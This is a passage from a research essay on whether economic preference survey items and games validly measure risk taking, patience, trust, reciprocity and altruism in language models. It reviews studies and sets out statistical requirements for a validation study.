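The steering results come from single decisions by small models, which may represent themselves less accurately than larger ones. Nobody outside the developers can repeat the experiment on the leading closed models. The balloon game is also technically weak because the models rarely answer it with a bare number, so its scores use only about 4 percent of the total probability. The card game doesn't have this problem and gave the same pattern. Han and colleagues studied only models that answer without reasoning first, and reasoning can change a model's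 choices considerably.

The larger gap is that none of the four studies gave the same models both the items of the Preference Survey Module and the matching games. Three of them measured risk taking with card or balloon games, while the module's items predict choices between a lottery and a safe payment. Even in people, results from such tasks agree poorly with one another. Gu and colleagues included risk and reciprocity, but compared general principles with particular scenarios. None of the studies has a separate category for patience, trust or altruism.

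The questionnaires also differ. The module's risk self-rating is broader than a question about a strategy in one game and narrower than a personality trait, so its predictive power might fall between theirs. That would still be modest in separate sessions, where the correlation for intentions in the card game was 0.12. These experiments provide evidence about self-descriptions but don't test the module's quantitative items, because none of them asked a model to fill in a hypothetical price list.

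## What each survey item asks of a model, and how models play the matching game

Falk and colleagues wrote the Preference Survey Module for people with money to spend, plans for next year and long experience of dealing with strangers. A chatbot in a new session has none of these but will usually answer anyway, and its answer to a hypothetical price list looks just like a student's. To interpret that answer, we need to know whether models have any counterpart to the circumstances the item relies on, and how they play the game it is meant to predict.

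### Risk taking

The module's risk list offers a choice between an even chance of 300 euros and a safe payment. Economists expect people's choices to depend on what else they own, since 300 euros matters less to someone with savings. A student answers with her own bank balance in mind, although the question doesn't mention it. A model has no bank balance, so it must either ignore wealth or assume a typical respondent's. If it invests for a client, it can take the client's wealth into account, but only if the prompt states it.

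The self-rating of general willingness to take risks assumes that the respondent faces risks, for example in driving, health and work. The nearest equivalents for an AI agent are actions such as deleting files without a backup or running untested code. Researchers could write an item about those actions, but the weights from Bonn wouldn't apply to it. Most existing estimates of models' risk aversion come from choices between portfolios, and no study appears to have compared such choices with the module's self-rating.

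### Patience

The patience list offers 100 euros today or a larger sum in 12 months. A student who waits gives up a year's use of the money, but a model gives up nothing because it has nothing to buy, and its developer may have withdrawn it before the year is over. In the self-rating, respondents compare themselves with others, which a model could take to mean people or other chatbots. Long tasks provide a closer equivalent to the student's choice, since an agent can spend an hour writing tests now to save time later, although this trade-off involves work rather than money.

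*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes a conversation in which a model had picked a switching point in a list of choices between 20 cents in four weeks and a sooner payment that fell from 20 to 13 cents. When the user asked how it knew, the model replied that it had no use for money and had estimated a discount rate commonly observed in people. A model's explanation of its own answer may be wrong, but if this one is right, the list measured the model's beliefs about human patience.

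*Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2023) is an early study that measured the patience of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 22 languages. The researchers told the models to act as survey participants. The models sometimes replied that they had no preferences, so the researchers wrote a reply in which the model agreed to take part and inserted it into the conversation history. Each question offered a choice between 1,000 tokens (a made-up currency) in one month and a larger amount one to 36 months later, at annual interest rates from 5 to 200 percent.

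GPT-3.5 chose the later payment 22 percent of the time, and this share hardly changed with the interest rate. No discount rate can describe such choices. GPT-4 did respond to interest, so Goli and Singh could estimate its annual discount rate δ from

value today = r / (1 + δ)^(d/12)

where r is the reward and d the delay in months. Across groups of languages, δ was about 2, so GPT-4 would need roughly 3,000 tokens in a year to give up 1,000 now. It was 1.19 in English with dollars instead of tokens, compared with 0.04 to 0.30 in similar studies of people. When GPT-4 reasoned before choosing, its δ in the token questions fell to between 1.2 and 1.5. The language mattered too. GPT-4 chose the later payment 29 percent of the time in Malay but only 5 percent of the time in Russian.

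The module's list would have given every respondent with a δ above 0.85 the same score. The list ends at 185 euros, which corresponds to a δ of 0.85, so anyone more impatient would take the 100 euros today in all 25 rows. A respondent with a δ of 1.19, for example, would need 219 euros to wait.

It is doubtful that a discount rate means anything for newer models. Tak and colleagues estimated how the probability of waiting depends on the length of the delay and the size of the premium. For most of the models they tested, including several that reason before answering, that probability didn't change consistently in the expected directions. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) allows that AI agents may follow different kinds of discount function from people, and recommends checking whether a fitted function is stable across contexts before comparing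 it with human ones.

Cook and colleagues measured patience with a job search, which requires no list of payments. Each day, a model playing an unemployed worker receives a benefit and a job offer. If it accepts, it earns the offered wage every day from then on. If it declines, it gets another offer the next day. A patient worker turns down low offers, so the lowest wage a model accepts implies a daily discount factor β, the value today of a dollar received tomorrow.

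Suppose the benefit is 100 dollars, and offers are either 150 or 250 with equal chances. Accepting 150 is worth 150/(1 − β). The value V of holding out for 250 satisfies

V = 100 + β × [½ × 250/(1 − β) + ½ × V]

The two are equal at β = 0.5. A worker with a higher β holds out, and one with a lower β accepts 150.

The models' average estimates were mostly between 0.2 and 0.8. Even at 0.8, a dollar in 30 days is worth about a tenth of a cent today. GPT-4's annual δ of 2 corresponds to a daily factor of 0.997, so the much greater impatience implied by these estimates is hard to believe, even for a model. The prompt also told the models to maximise lifetime income, which gave them little reason to prefer early payment. It is more likely that they failed to work out what waiting was worth, since nearly all of them sometimes accepted wages below the benefit. The estimates also changed with the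 story. Mistral Small 3.1's β was 0.46 higher in the job-search version than in a version about selling a financial asset, while Phi 4's was 0.38 lower.

### Trust

In one of the two trust items, respondents rate how well it describes them to assume that people have the best intentions until convinced otherwise. This presupposes that respondents remember dealing with people, but a model's memory of a user normally ends with the session. The item does have a practical meaning for a chatbot, which must decide, for example, whether someone who asks about a poison is a worried parent or a poisoner. But developers train models to handle such requests, and that training does not necessarily affect how much money a model would send to a stranger.

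The amount sent in the investment game (also called the trust game) is itself ambiguous. Suppose a sender has E dollars and sends x, the experimenter multiplies this by m, and the receiver returns a share r of the multiplied amount. The sender ends up with

E − x + r × m × x = E + (r × m − 1) × x

A selfish sender who cares only about the average result sends everything if the expected r is above 1/m, and nothing otherwise. When the experimenter triples the amount, the threshold is one third. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which people returned 37 percent on average. A selfish sender who expects 37 percent back sends everything, while another with the same preferences who expects 32 percent sends nothing. A generous sender may send money while expecting little back. The amount sent therefore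 depends on the sender's beliefs about others as well as their preferences.

Yan and colleagues measured the belief separately in 20 models. They showed a model five past transactions and asked what share of 100 tokens the next receiver would return. They then used the model's answer to simulate five new transactions, showed these to the model in a new prompt, and repeated this 30 times. Each answer falls between the examples and the model's prior expectation, so the answers move towards that expectation over many rounds.

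Suppose the model's prior expectation is a return of 37 percent, and this counts for a quarter of its answer. If the examples show a return of 50 percent, the model answers about 47 percent. The next examples average 47 percent, and the answer falls to about 44 percent. To check that the starting point didn't matter, the team ran the process 30 times from each of nine starting values.

GPT-4.1's predictions were the closest to the human distribution of returns. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 predicted lower returns than people make on average, while Llama 3.1 70B's predictions clustered around two values. These predictions are about people, because the prompt had the model play a researcher predicting someone else's behaviour.

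The team then tested whether GPT-4.1's expectations predicted how much it would return as the receiver after seeing one past transaction. Predictions based on its own prior correlated with its returns at 0.823, compared with 0.817 for the human prior and 0.794 for a prior that treated every share as equally likely. Most of the agreement therefore came from the transaction in the prompt, and GPT-4.1's own prior added little. The test also measures only what the model returns, so it can't show whether a model that expects more sends more.

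Older evidence suggests that what chatbots sent did not depend much on such expectations. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* used versions of ChatGPT-4, Bard and Claude from late 2023 and early 2024. In a single round, all three sent about half of their points, as people did. In a six-round game with the same partner, people sent about 14 points more in the next round when their partner returned a share 10 percentage points higher. ChatGPT-4 and Bard hardly reacted, and Claude sent slightly less. But each chatbot played both sides of several games within one reply, so it never had to guess a stranger's behaviour.

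### Positive reciprocity

The module's gift item is about thanking someone for a lift with a bottle of wine. A model never does this, so it can only answer by saying what a polite person would do. The hypothetical investment game fits an agent better, since an agent that bargains with other agents can answer one concession with another, although it would be giving away its client's money rather than its own.

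In a single-round game, the three chatbots in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* repaid trust more generously than people, returning 23 to 32 percent of the points they held compared with people's 17 percent. In the first round of a six-round game, people returned 34 percent and ChatGPT-4 returned 51 percent, but Bard and Claude returned only 17 to 21 percent. A researcher would therefore judge Claude more reciprocal than people after using the single-round game, but less reciprocal after using the six-round game.

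Leng and Yuan (2023), in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, came to the opposite conclusion about GPT-4. They found that its choices gave more weight to fairness than people's did but were less likely to reward cooperation. The two results are compatible if a model returns a lot because it favours equal outcomes. A model that would give half to anybody also gives half to a player who has been kind, but not because of the kindness.

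Reciprocity is therefore better measured by how much the returned share rises with the amount sent than by the average share returned. In the six-round game, when the sender sent 10 percentage points more, human receivers increased the share they returned by about 3 points. Claude increased it by 1 point, and the other two chatbots by 0.3 or less. The module's item covers four amounts received, so it allows this calculation, but averaging the four answers would hide the difference.

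### Altruism

The altruism items are designed for respondents with an income to give from. A student who donates part of a 1,000-euro windfall has less to spend on herself, but a model that gives away imaginary money loses nothing. If an agent donated from a client's budget without permission, that would be theft rather than generosity.

Models also usually play a different game from the one used in Bonn. The students there donated to a charity, while models mostly play the dictator game, in which the recipient is another player. Half is an obvious fair share when two players split money, but not when a student donates to a charity.

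To describe the near-equal splits that most of their ten open models chose, Cook and colleagues used a utility function that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999:

utility = own money − a × (amount by which one is ahead) − b × (amount by which one is behind)

(Cook and colleagues call the weight a "α", which most economists use for b.) Suppose a dictator gives away g out of 100, where g is at most 50. The dictator is then ahead by 100 − 2g, and the utility is

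(100 − g) − a × (100 − 2g) = 100 × (1 − a) + (2a − 1) × g

If a is above 0.5, utility rises with every unit given, up to 50. Beyond that, the dictator has less than the recipient, and utility drops by 1 + 2b per unit, so the best choice is an equal split. With an a of 0.6, for example, keeping everything gives a utility of 40 and splitting equally gives 50. If a is below 0.5, the dictator keeps everything. At exactly 0.5, all gifts from 0 to 50 are equally good.

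An equal split therefore shows that a is above 0.5 but not by how much. Cook and colleagues get more precise estimates by adding random noise to the utility and fitting the spread of the offers. They report logarithms, which convert to estimates of a from 1.5 for Phi 4 to 3.7 for OLMo 2, with Llama 4 Maverick far lower at 0.17. Gemma 3 always gave nothing, so they could not estimate its weights. The human averages they cite for the two weights are 0.42 and 0.49. Both are below 0.5, so every model estimate except Llama 4 Maverick's is higher, even if the different lettering has caused the two weights to be swapped.

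Eight of the nine estimates of a are above 1. Taken literally, this means that a player who is ahead would rather destroy a dollar of its own than keep it, because it loses 1 but gains a from reducing the lead. That would be a strange preference, and Cook and colleagues didn't test it by offering the models a chance to destroy money. Until someone does, it is safer to conclude only that these models usually choose about half.

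The models' explanations are another reason for caution, because they suggest the models may partly have been playing the ultimatum game instead. In this version of the dictator game, a dictator whose offer is rejected keeps the whole sum, so fear of rejection is no reason to give. Yet Phi 4's explanation for offering 40 percent was that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". Gemma 3 offered next to nothing, and its explanation was that it was betting the other player would accept.

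The offers also depended on whether the model was an adviser or the player. Llama 4 Scout recommended offering about 1 percent when it advised a player, but offered about 45 percent when it was the player. Mistral Small 3.1 also recommended about 1 percent as an adviser. It offered 16 percent when the prompt addressed it directly as a player, and 44 percent when the prompt described the game in the third person and gave it the player's role. A chatbot is more often an adviser than a player, so the near-equal splits may be a poor guide to the advice its users get.

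Cook and colleagues then removed the social framing while keeping the payoffs. In one version, a currency trader can offer a buyer a discount of any size, which replaces the gift. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full price. Offers generally moved towards zero as the scenarios became more anonymous and less about sharing, and both Llama 4 models offered nothing in the currency versions. The models' written reasoning suggests that the new descriptions worked partly by keeping the models from recalling research on the original games.

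A generous person who shares a windfall with a stranger would not give a financial institution a discount for no reason, and it would be odd to call that refusal selfish. The change in the models' choices therefore doesn't show that their earlier generosity was only recitation. To know how much of the change is specific to models, we would need to see people face the same choices in both versions.

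### Negative reciprocity

For the remaining self-rating, respondents say how willing they are to punish unfair behaviour even at a cost to themselves. A model has no income to lose, so it has no cost of its own to weigh. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) goes further and argues that a machine's rejection of a low offer lacks social meaning because it isn't an act of norm enforcement. But a client whose agent rejects a low offer still loses the deal, so it is useful to know when an agent will do this.

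In the ultimatum game, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o would accept as little as 1 dollar out of 100 in all 100 runs. Llama and Qwen also accepted less than people do, while DeepSeek did not. The lowest offer a player will accept sets an upper limit on b, the weight on being behind. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses this approach. Accepting x out of 100 gives a utility of x − b × (100 − 2x), and rejecting it gives zero. Someone who is just willing to accept 20 therefore has a b of 20/60, or 0.33. For GPT-4o, b can be at most 1/98, or about 0.01.

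GPT-4o also gave away exactly half in every run of the dictator game, which implies an a of at least 0.5. Its choices therefore seem to reflect an aversion to getting more than the other player but not to getting less. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people dislike getting less at least as much as getting more. Training a model to put others first might produce GPT-4o's pattern. GPT-4o could also be giving textbook answers, since an even split is a well-known response to the dictator game and accepting any positive offer is the standard game-theoretic solution for the responder in the ultimatum game.

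Models look much more punitive when they are not the victim. In a third-party punishment game, a player sees one stranger divide money with another and can pay to punish an unfair division. In *Outraged AI* (2025), the odds that o3-mini would punish were 11.7 times those for people. If people punished half of the time, o3-mini would punish about 92 percent of the time. People punished more as the division became more unfair and less as the cost rose. The models' punishment jumped as soon as the split changed from 15:15 to 16:14, then stayed high. The cost generally affected models less than people. We would expect this if the cost means little to a model.

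*Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) reports high punishment rates in a similar game for several models, including GPT-4o, which accepted a single dollar when it was the victim. The prompts differ between the studies, so we can't be sure that the model's role explains the contrast. But reciprocity concerns how one responds to one's own treatment, which is different from punishing on someone else's behalf, and the answer to a general question about punishing unfairness could reflect either.

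*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested for retaliation more directly. Players repeatedly contributed tokens to a shared project and could then pay to punish one another. The option to punish raised people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered those of models of various sizes by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. The punishment a model received in one round was almost uncorrelated with the punishment it dealt in the next (−0.13 to 0.12). In 2023, Leng and Yuan had found a strong tendency to retaliate in GPT-4, so the evidence on whether models punish unfair treatment is contradictory. Even in people, the module predicts negative reciprocity less well than it predicts any other preference.

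For none of the six preferences does any study appear to have given the same models both the module's items and the matching game.

| Preference | Survey items | Game played by models | What models did | Items and game compared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk taking | Lottery list; general self-rating | Choices between portfolios | Risk averse on average, but the degree depends on wording | No |
| Patience | Delayed-payment list; self-rating relative to others | Delayed payments; job search | GPT-4 was far less patient than people; most models in a newer study fit no normal discounting pattern | No |
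| Trust | Amount sent; assuming the best intentions | Investment game | Early chatbots sent about half, as people did | No |
| Positive reciprocity | Amounts returned; thank-you wine | Investment game | Early chatbots returned more than people in a single round, but barely responded to the amount sent | No |
| Altruism | Gift from a windfall; willingness to share | Dictator game | Mostly near-equal splits, with less given when the prompt hid the social setting | No |
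| Negative reciprocity | Accepting low offers; willingness to punish | Ultimatum game; third-party punishment | GPT-4o accepted 1 percent; several models punished more than people as outsiders | No |

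## What a validation study for language models would have to show

A researcher could give the module's twelve items and the matching games to 20 models in a day, then compute the same six correlations that Falk and colleagues computed for students in Bonn. The correlations would have a different meaning, however, because the original ones, such as the 0.41 for risk taking, describe how students differed from one another. Researchers studying models therefore have to specify what they are comparing in place of students.

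### What varies between observations

A validation study could correlate survey answers with choices in incentivised games across different models, versions of one model, system prompts or personas given to one model, or repeated random answers to a single prompt. Each correlation would support a different claim.

| What varies | What a high correlation would show | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
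| Models | The item ranks models by their behaviour | A firm choosing between models |
| Versions of one model | The item registers changes from retraining | A firm deciding whether to accept an update |
| System prompts or personas | The item registers the effect of instructions | A developer writing a system prompt |
| Random answers to one prompt | Nothing, because it is zero by construction in separate sessions | Nobody |

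The last row follows from how models produce answers. With a fixed prompt and fixed weights, each new session gives an independent draw. If a model rates itself 7 in one session and 6 in another, the difference is chance and can't predict which lottery it picks in a third. The correlation between ratings and lottery choices is therefore zero even if the model has a firm attitude to risk, so a researcher who relied on such samples would reject the survey items for no good reason.

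The other correlations can contradict one another. In this invented example, three models each answer under three system prompts. Each cell gives the model's self-rated risk taking, from 0 to 10, followed by the number of lotteries it chose out of 10.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | 4, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Model B | 5, 6 | 6, 5 | 7, 4 | 6, 5 |
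| Model C | 8, 9 | 9, 8 | 10, 7 | 9, 8 |

The correlation between self-ratings and gambling is 1 across the models' averages but −1 across the prompts within each model. Pooling all nine cells gives 0.8, which describes neither relationship. A firm choosing between the three models could rely on their self-ratings. But a developer who replaced prompt 1 with prompt 3 because the model then rated itself bolder would get a model that gambled less.

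The table also provides only three observations for the firm's question, although it appears to contain nine. More prompts or repetitions would make each average more precise but would not add a model. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns against treating dependent observations as independent and asks researchers to define the unit of analysis in advance. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) is a good example. It averages each model's repeated runs and counts its nine models as nine observations when comparing them by their providers' origin.

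### Whether an item measures the same thing in a model

Psychologists often describe the answer to an item as

score = intercept + loading × trait + noise

An item's loading is how much its score rises for each unit of the trait, and its intercept is the score of a respondent whose trait is zero. Full measurement invariance requires both to be the same in two populations. If a risk self-rating has a loading of 1 in both people and models, but an intercept of 1 in people and 3 in models, a rating of 5 indicates a trait of 4 in a person and 2 in a model.

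Even so, the rating would rank the models correctly, because they all share the same intercept. *Position* (2025) calls this weaker condition, equal loadings with different intercepts, metric invariance. It isn't enough to claim that a model is more patient than the average German, since Lin requires equal intercepts (or, for rating scales, equal thresholds between answers) to compare average scores. Ranking models against one another avoids the comparison with people, but the item must still work the same way in each model.

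Personality questionnaires have failed such tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment in which three models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, which shifted scores by up to 1.5 points. The answers could look consistent within a scale and still not show the five traits the questionnaire measures in people. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, compared people with three models on two questionnaires and concluded that the questionnaires don't validly measure similar traits in models.

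Nobody seems to have run such a test on the economic items, and the module is too short for it. With two items per preference, a study can check whether the answers agree, but not whether they reflect one trait or several. A validation study should therefore start from the longer list of about 30 candidate items per preference, with some worded in reverse to detect a habit of agreeing.

A broader response tendency could affect all the self-ratings. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, values, well-being and other subjects. A single component explained 47.1 percent of the differences between models in questionnaire scores. Scores from questionnaires on empathy, mindfulness and emotion regulation correlated with it above 0.9, as did scores from one designed to detect flattering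 answers. Models at one end of the component were more likely to claim feelings and bodily experiences, and less likely to endorse socially desirable statements.

The 47.1 percent may be somewhat inflated, because the team weighted the items by the main pattern in the models' own answers instead of using the questionnaires' official scoring, and this weighting favours whatever differs most between the models. The finding still points to a risk for the module. If some models more readily agree that a statement describes them, they may rate themselves as more trusting, more generous and more willing to take risks than other models do, without differing from them in any of these preferences.

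### Items and results in the training data

A model may also have been trained on the test. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models' familiarity with four questionnaires on personality, values and morality. The models correctly filled in an item's missing key word 39 percent of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79 percent of the time. The models also identified the trait an item measures almost perfectly. GPT-5 could produce a requested score to within 0.1 points on average, while random answers on a five-point scale would miss by about 1.7.

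Not all of this is evidence of memorisation. Anyone who knows the word "reserved" can guess that it has to do with extraversion. When the models recalled an item from its number alone, their versions were on average no closer to the original than a general description of the trait was. A model that can produce a requested score could fake its answers, but it may not do so unprompted. The study also covered no economic items.

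The games are no safer. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), researchers showed models the instructions for a well-known experiment on price forecasts. Several, including o3 and GPT-4.1, correctly named the paper and its authors and described the main findings. But none gave the correct height of the price bubbles, with most answers between 100 and 300 when the true figure was near 1,000. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) argues more generally that a model's behaviour in a game may simply repeat published results.

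Contamination of both the survey items and the game could even make the items look valid. Suppose ten models recognise both tests from their training data, rate themselves as generous and give away half, which is the textbook answer. Another ten recognise neither test, rate themselves lower and give less. Self-ratings and gifts would be strongly correlated across the 20 models, but the correlation would reflect the models' exposure to the tests.

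To check whether a model's choices depend on recognising a famous game, researchers can rewrite the game as new scenarios and keep these unpublished until the study is over. In a separate session, they can ask each model whether it can identify the source of the original text. If a survey item predicts choices in the new scenarios as well as in the famous game, that is evidence for its validity. If it predicts choices only in the famous game, the result supports using it only to predict how models answer well-known tests.

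### Imitating respondents

*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* (2026) ran the Global Preference Survey on eight language models, but to test how well they could stand in for about 70,000 of the original respondents, from 74 countries. Each prompt gave one respondent's age, gender, location and other details, and asked the survey question in the local language. The researchers then compared the model's answer with the respondent's. The match was modest for individuals and worse for countries. The best model, GPT-4o, reproduced only 13 of 35 published findings about countries, such as the link between patience and national income.

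A model succeeds at this task if its answers match the risk attitude of the person it is playing. A perfect imitator could have any attitude to risk of its own, or none. Poor imitation doesn't show that a model has a firm default preference, since the model may just know little about Bolivia. Lin treats simulating people and characterising a model as separate goals that need different evidence.

In a validation study of models' own preferences, all the personas from one model count as one respondent. A researcher could correlate self-rated risk taking with choices between lotteries across 70,000 of them and get a very precise estimate, but it would describe the relationship the model predicts between people's answers.

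The simulation also shows that consistency is little evidence of accuracy. The simulated country averages were often wrong, but when the researchers split each country's simulated respondents into random halves, the averages of the two halves correlated at 0.99, slightly higher than for the real respondents.

Telling models to answer like a human can also hide the differences that a validation study needs. When Plisiecki and colleagues told models to answer as a typical human, the models' answers to many items became more alike. A study of default preferences should therefore either assign no role or use the system prompt of the intended product.

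### How many models are enough

To find the uncertainty of a correlation r, statisticians transform it to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

A correlation of 0.41 gives a Fisher z of 0.436. With 20 models, the 95 percent interval for z is 0.436 ± 1.96/√17, or −0.040 to 0.911. This corresponds to a correlation between −0.04 and 0.72.

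| Respondents | 95 percent interval around a correlation of 0.41 |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.30 to 0.83 |
| 20 | −0.04 to 0.72 |
| 50 | 0.15 to 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.23 to 0.56 |
| 409 | 0.33 to 0.49 |

An observed correlation of 0.41 across 20 models could come from a useless item or from one better than any in the Bonn study. A study would need about 45 models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.41. If it observed a correlation of 0.41, it would need about 245 models to rule out a true value below 0.3.

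These figures assume that the models are independent, although many share training data, methods or a developer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. *Hidden Clones* (2026) estimates that 17 models that answer questions about images provide less information than three independent models would.

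Twenty models can count as more than three or four independent ones, because a correlation depends on how each model differs from the average, and a tendency that all of them share drops out. Sharing it makes the remaining differences smaller and harder to measure, but doesn't bias the result. Most of the overlap in *Hidden Clones* seems to be common to all 17 models, since the same method would have given almost the same estimate if they had all correlated with one another at 0.55.

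Clusters are more of a problem. Suppose 20 models come from five developers, with four models each. Suppose also that two models from the same developer correlate at 0.7 in their survey scores and at 0.7 in their choices, while models from different developers are unrelated. For a test of whether survey and choices are related at all, the number of independent models is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρₛ × ρ_c) = 20 / (1 + 3 × 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 8

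where m is the number of models per developer, and ρₛ and ρ_c are the two correlations. With eight models, the interval around 0.41 would run from about −0.41 to 0.86.

The evidence on clustering is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer more often give the same wrong answer. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of models from the same family on estimation problems were not detectably more similar than those of other models. Both studies used questions with right answers, so they don't settle how far preferences cluster. In the study by Plisiecki and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro were almost two thirds of the whole range apart on the main component, so a shared developer doesn't guarantee similar answers.

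A study should include models from as many developers as possible and report how alike their models are. To estimate uncertainty, it should resample whole developers instead of single models. If there are too few developers for a useful interval, researchers should report that rather than try to compensate with thousands of runs.

### Repeating and rewording the items

The first requirement is that an item gives a model roughly the same score when only irrelevant details change. According to Lin, changing the label "Case 1" to "(A)" was enough to alter models' moral judgments. A study should vary such labels as well as the wording, the order of the options and the direction of the scale. With a term added for random sampling, the earlier formula for averages over contexts also gives the reliability of an average over wordings:

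V / (V + W/k + S/(k × n))

V is again the variance between models, W is now the variance from differences in how a wording affects each model, and S is the variance from random sampling. The study uses k wordings and collects n answers to each.

Suppose V, W and S are all 1. A hundred answers to one wording give a reliability of 0.50, while ten answers to each of ten wordings give 0.90, because repeating a wording reduces only the sampling noise.

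Each item also needs its own session. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* cites evidence that models' self-reports move towards socially desirable answers by up to 1.2 standard deviations as items accumulate in a session.

If an item's reliability stays below about 0.5 even after averaging over ten wordings, it is unfit for judging individual models. An item with high reliability still has to be tested in the rest of the study.

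### Three measures of each preference

The study should measure all six preferences by self-rating, by hypothetical choice and by a choice with consequences. Each type of measurement should have its own session, because earlier answers can change later play. The module supplies the self-ratings and most of the hypothetical choices. For the choices with consequences, an agent could run a simulated business over many steps, so that each decision changes what it can do later.

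| Preference | A choice with consequences |
|---|---|
| Risk taking | Order from a reliable supplier, or from a cheaper one that sometimes fails to deliver |
| Patience | Spend early steps on a tool that speeds up later work, or finish small jobs at once |
| Trust | Pay another agent in advance, or insist on payment after delivery at a higher price |
| Positive reciprocity | Give up money to help an agent that helped earlier, compared with one that didn't |
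| Altruism | Give part of a spare budget to a charity, which the researchers then pay |
| Negative reciprocity | Give up a profitable deal with an agent that cheated earlier, compared with one that didn't |

Whether these tasks measure preferences depends on their details. The cheaper supplier has to be better on average but riskier, or the choice will test arithmetic rather than risk preference. In the trust task, the prompt should state how often agents deliver, so that differences between models' choices don't merely reflect different expectations. Researchers should also run each task both with a client's money and with a budget that has no stated purpose.

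Eighteen measures give 153 correlations. Eighteen of these are between two measures of the same preference and test convergent validity. The other 135 are between measures of different preferences, and 45 of those pair measures of the same kind, such as two self-ratings. Suppose self-rated risk taking correlates at 0.70 with self-rated altruism but at 0.35 with risky orders, while risky orders and donations correlate at only 0.10. The correlation between the self-ratings would then mostly come from something that doesn't affect the choices, perhaps the readiness to claim dispositions that Plisiecki and colleagues found.

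Researchers can measure that readiness with unrelated questionnaires and hold it constant. If self-rated altruism (x) correlates with donations (y) at 0.4, and readiness (z) correlates with the rating at 0.7 and with donations at 0.5, what remains is

(r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)) = (0.4 − 0.35) / √(0.51 × 0.75) ≈ 0.08

The rating would still predict donations at 0.4, so a firm that wanted only a forecast could use it, but a researcher couldn't call it a measure of altruism. The forecast might also fail as soon as a developer trained a model to talk about itself differently.

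The hypothetical choices pass this part if they predict the matching consequential choices clearly better than they predict the other five. They could then replace the more expensive consequential tasks in a first comparison of models. To be worth including, the self-ratings must also improve the prediction when added to the hypothetical choices, because hypothetical choices cost almost as little to collect.

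### Models with known preferences

Nobody knows an ordinary model's true preference, so a low correlation between a survey item and a game could mean that either one measures it badly. Researchers can fine-tune copies of an open model to have different, known preferences, as *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* did for risk aversion, and test both measures against them. A validation study would need a graded series rather than two copies, say eleven with a risk aversion β from 0 to 0.010.

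Suppose the self-rating falls by 4 points, from 7 to 3, along this series, and a change of wording typically moves it by 1 point. With one wording, we can then estimate a copy's β to within about 0.0025, a quarter of the range. Averaging over 16 wordings reduces the error to about 0.0006. An item that only separates the two ends of the series could identify an extreme model but couldn't rank ordinary ones.

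The training must not reveal the answers to the questions the model is asked later. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) meets this condition as Plunkett and colleagues do, by training a model on choices that follow from random preferences and asking about those preferences in a separate session. But both designs assign the preferences to invented people, so a test of default preferences would have to train the assistant in its normal role.

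If the training also stores a fact about the preference, as *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) warns it may, that fact could go out of date. The researchers could test for this by changing the copies' behaviour again in a different way, such as rewarding risky orders in the simulated business, and then repeating the question. A self-rating that follows both changes could help to detect unintended effects of training. An auditor shouldn't rely on it if it follows only the first, because unintended effects are unlikely to arise from neat examples of lottery choices.

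This part also tests discriminant validity more precisely than a sample of commercial models can. Training copies to take risks should change their risk scores but not their altruism scores. Success would not show that the item works in a commercial model.

### Predicting delegated tasks

An item that predicts a model's choices in a game is useful only to someone who cares about that game. A validation study would therefore also have to show that the item predicts the model's choices in tasks people delegate, such as investing savings, negotiating a contract or planning a software project, and that these tasks were not used to choose the items.

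Choosing items and testing them on the same data is far riskier with a few models than it was in Bonn. If a researcher tried 30 items that were unrelated to the task and to one another, the best of them would typically correlate with the task by chance at about 0.11 in a sample of 409 people, but at about 0.50 in a sample of 20 models. The researcher should either fix the module's twelve items and weights in advance, or choose new ones on one set of models and test them on other developers' models and on new tasks.

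The study should also test whether the items predict behaviour better than simple alternatives do. Yan and colleagues made such a comparison for GPT-4.1's expectations about trust and found that the expectations added little. For survey items, the alternatives could be the model's size, its developer, and five short runs of the task. If five short runs predict a month of trading better than the items do, a firm should pay for the runs.

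How strong the correlation has to be depends on the decision. If the scores are normally distributed, the chance that the higher-scoring of two models is also the one that takes more risk in the task is

½ + arcsin(r)/π

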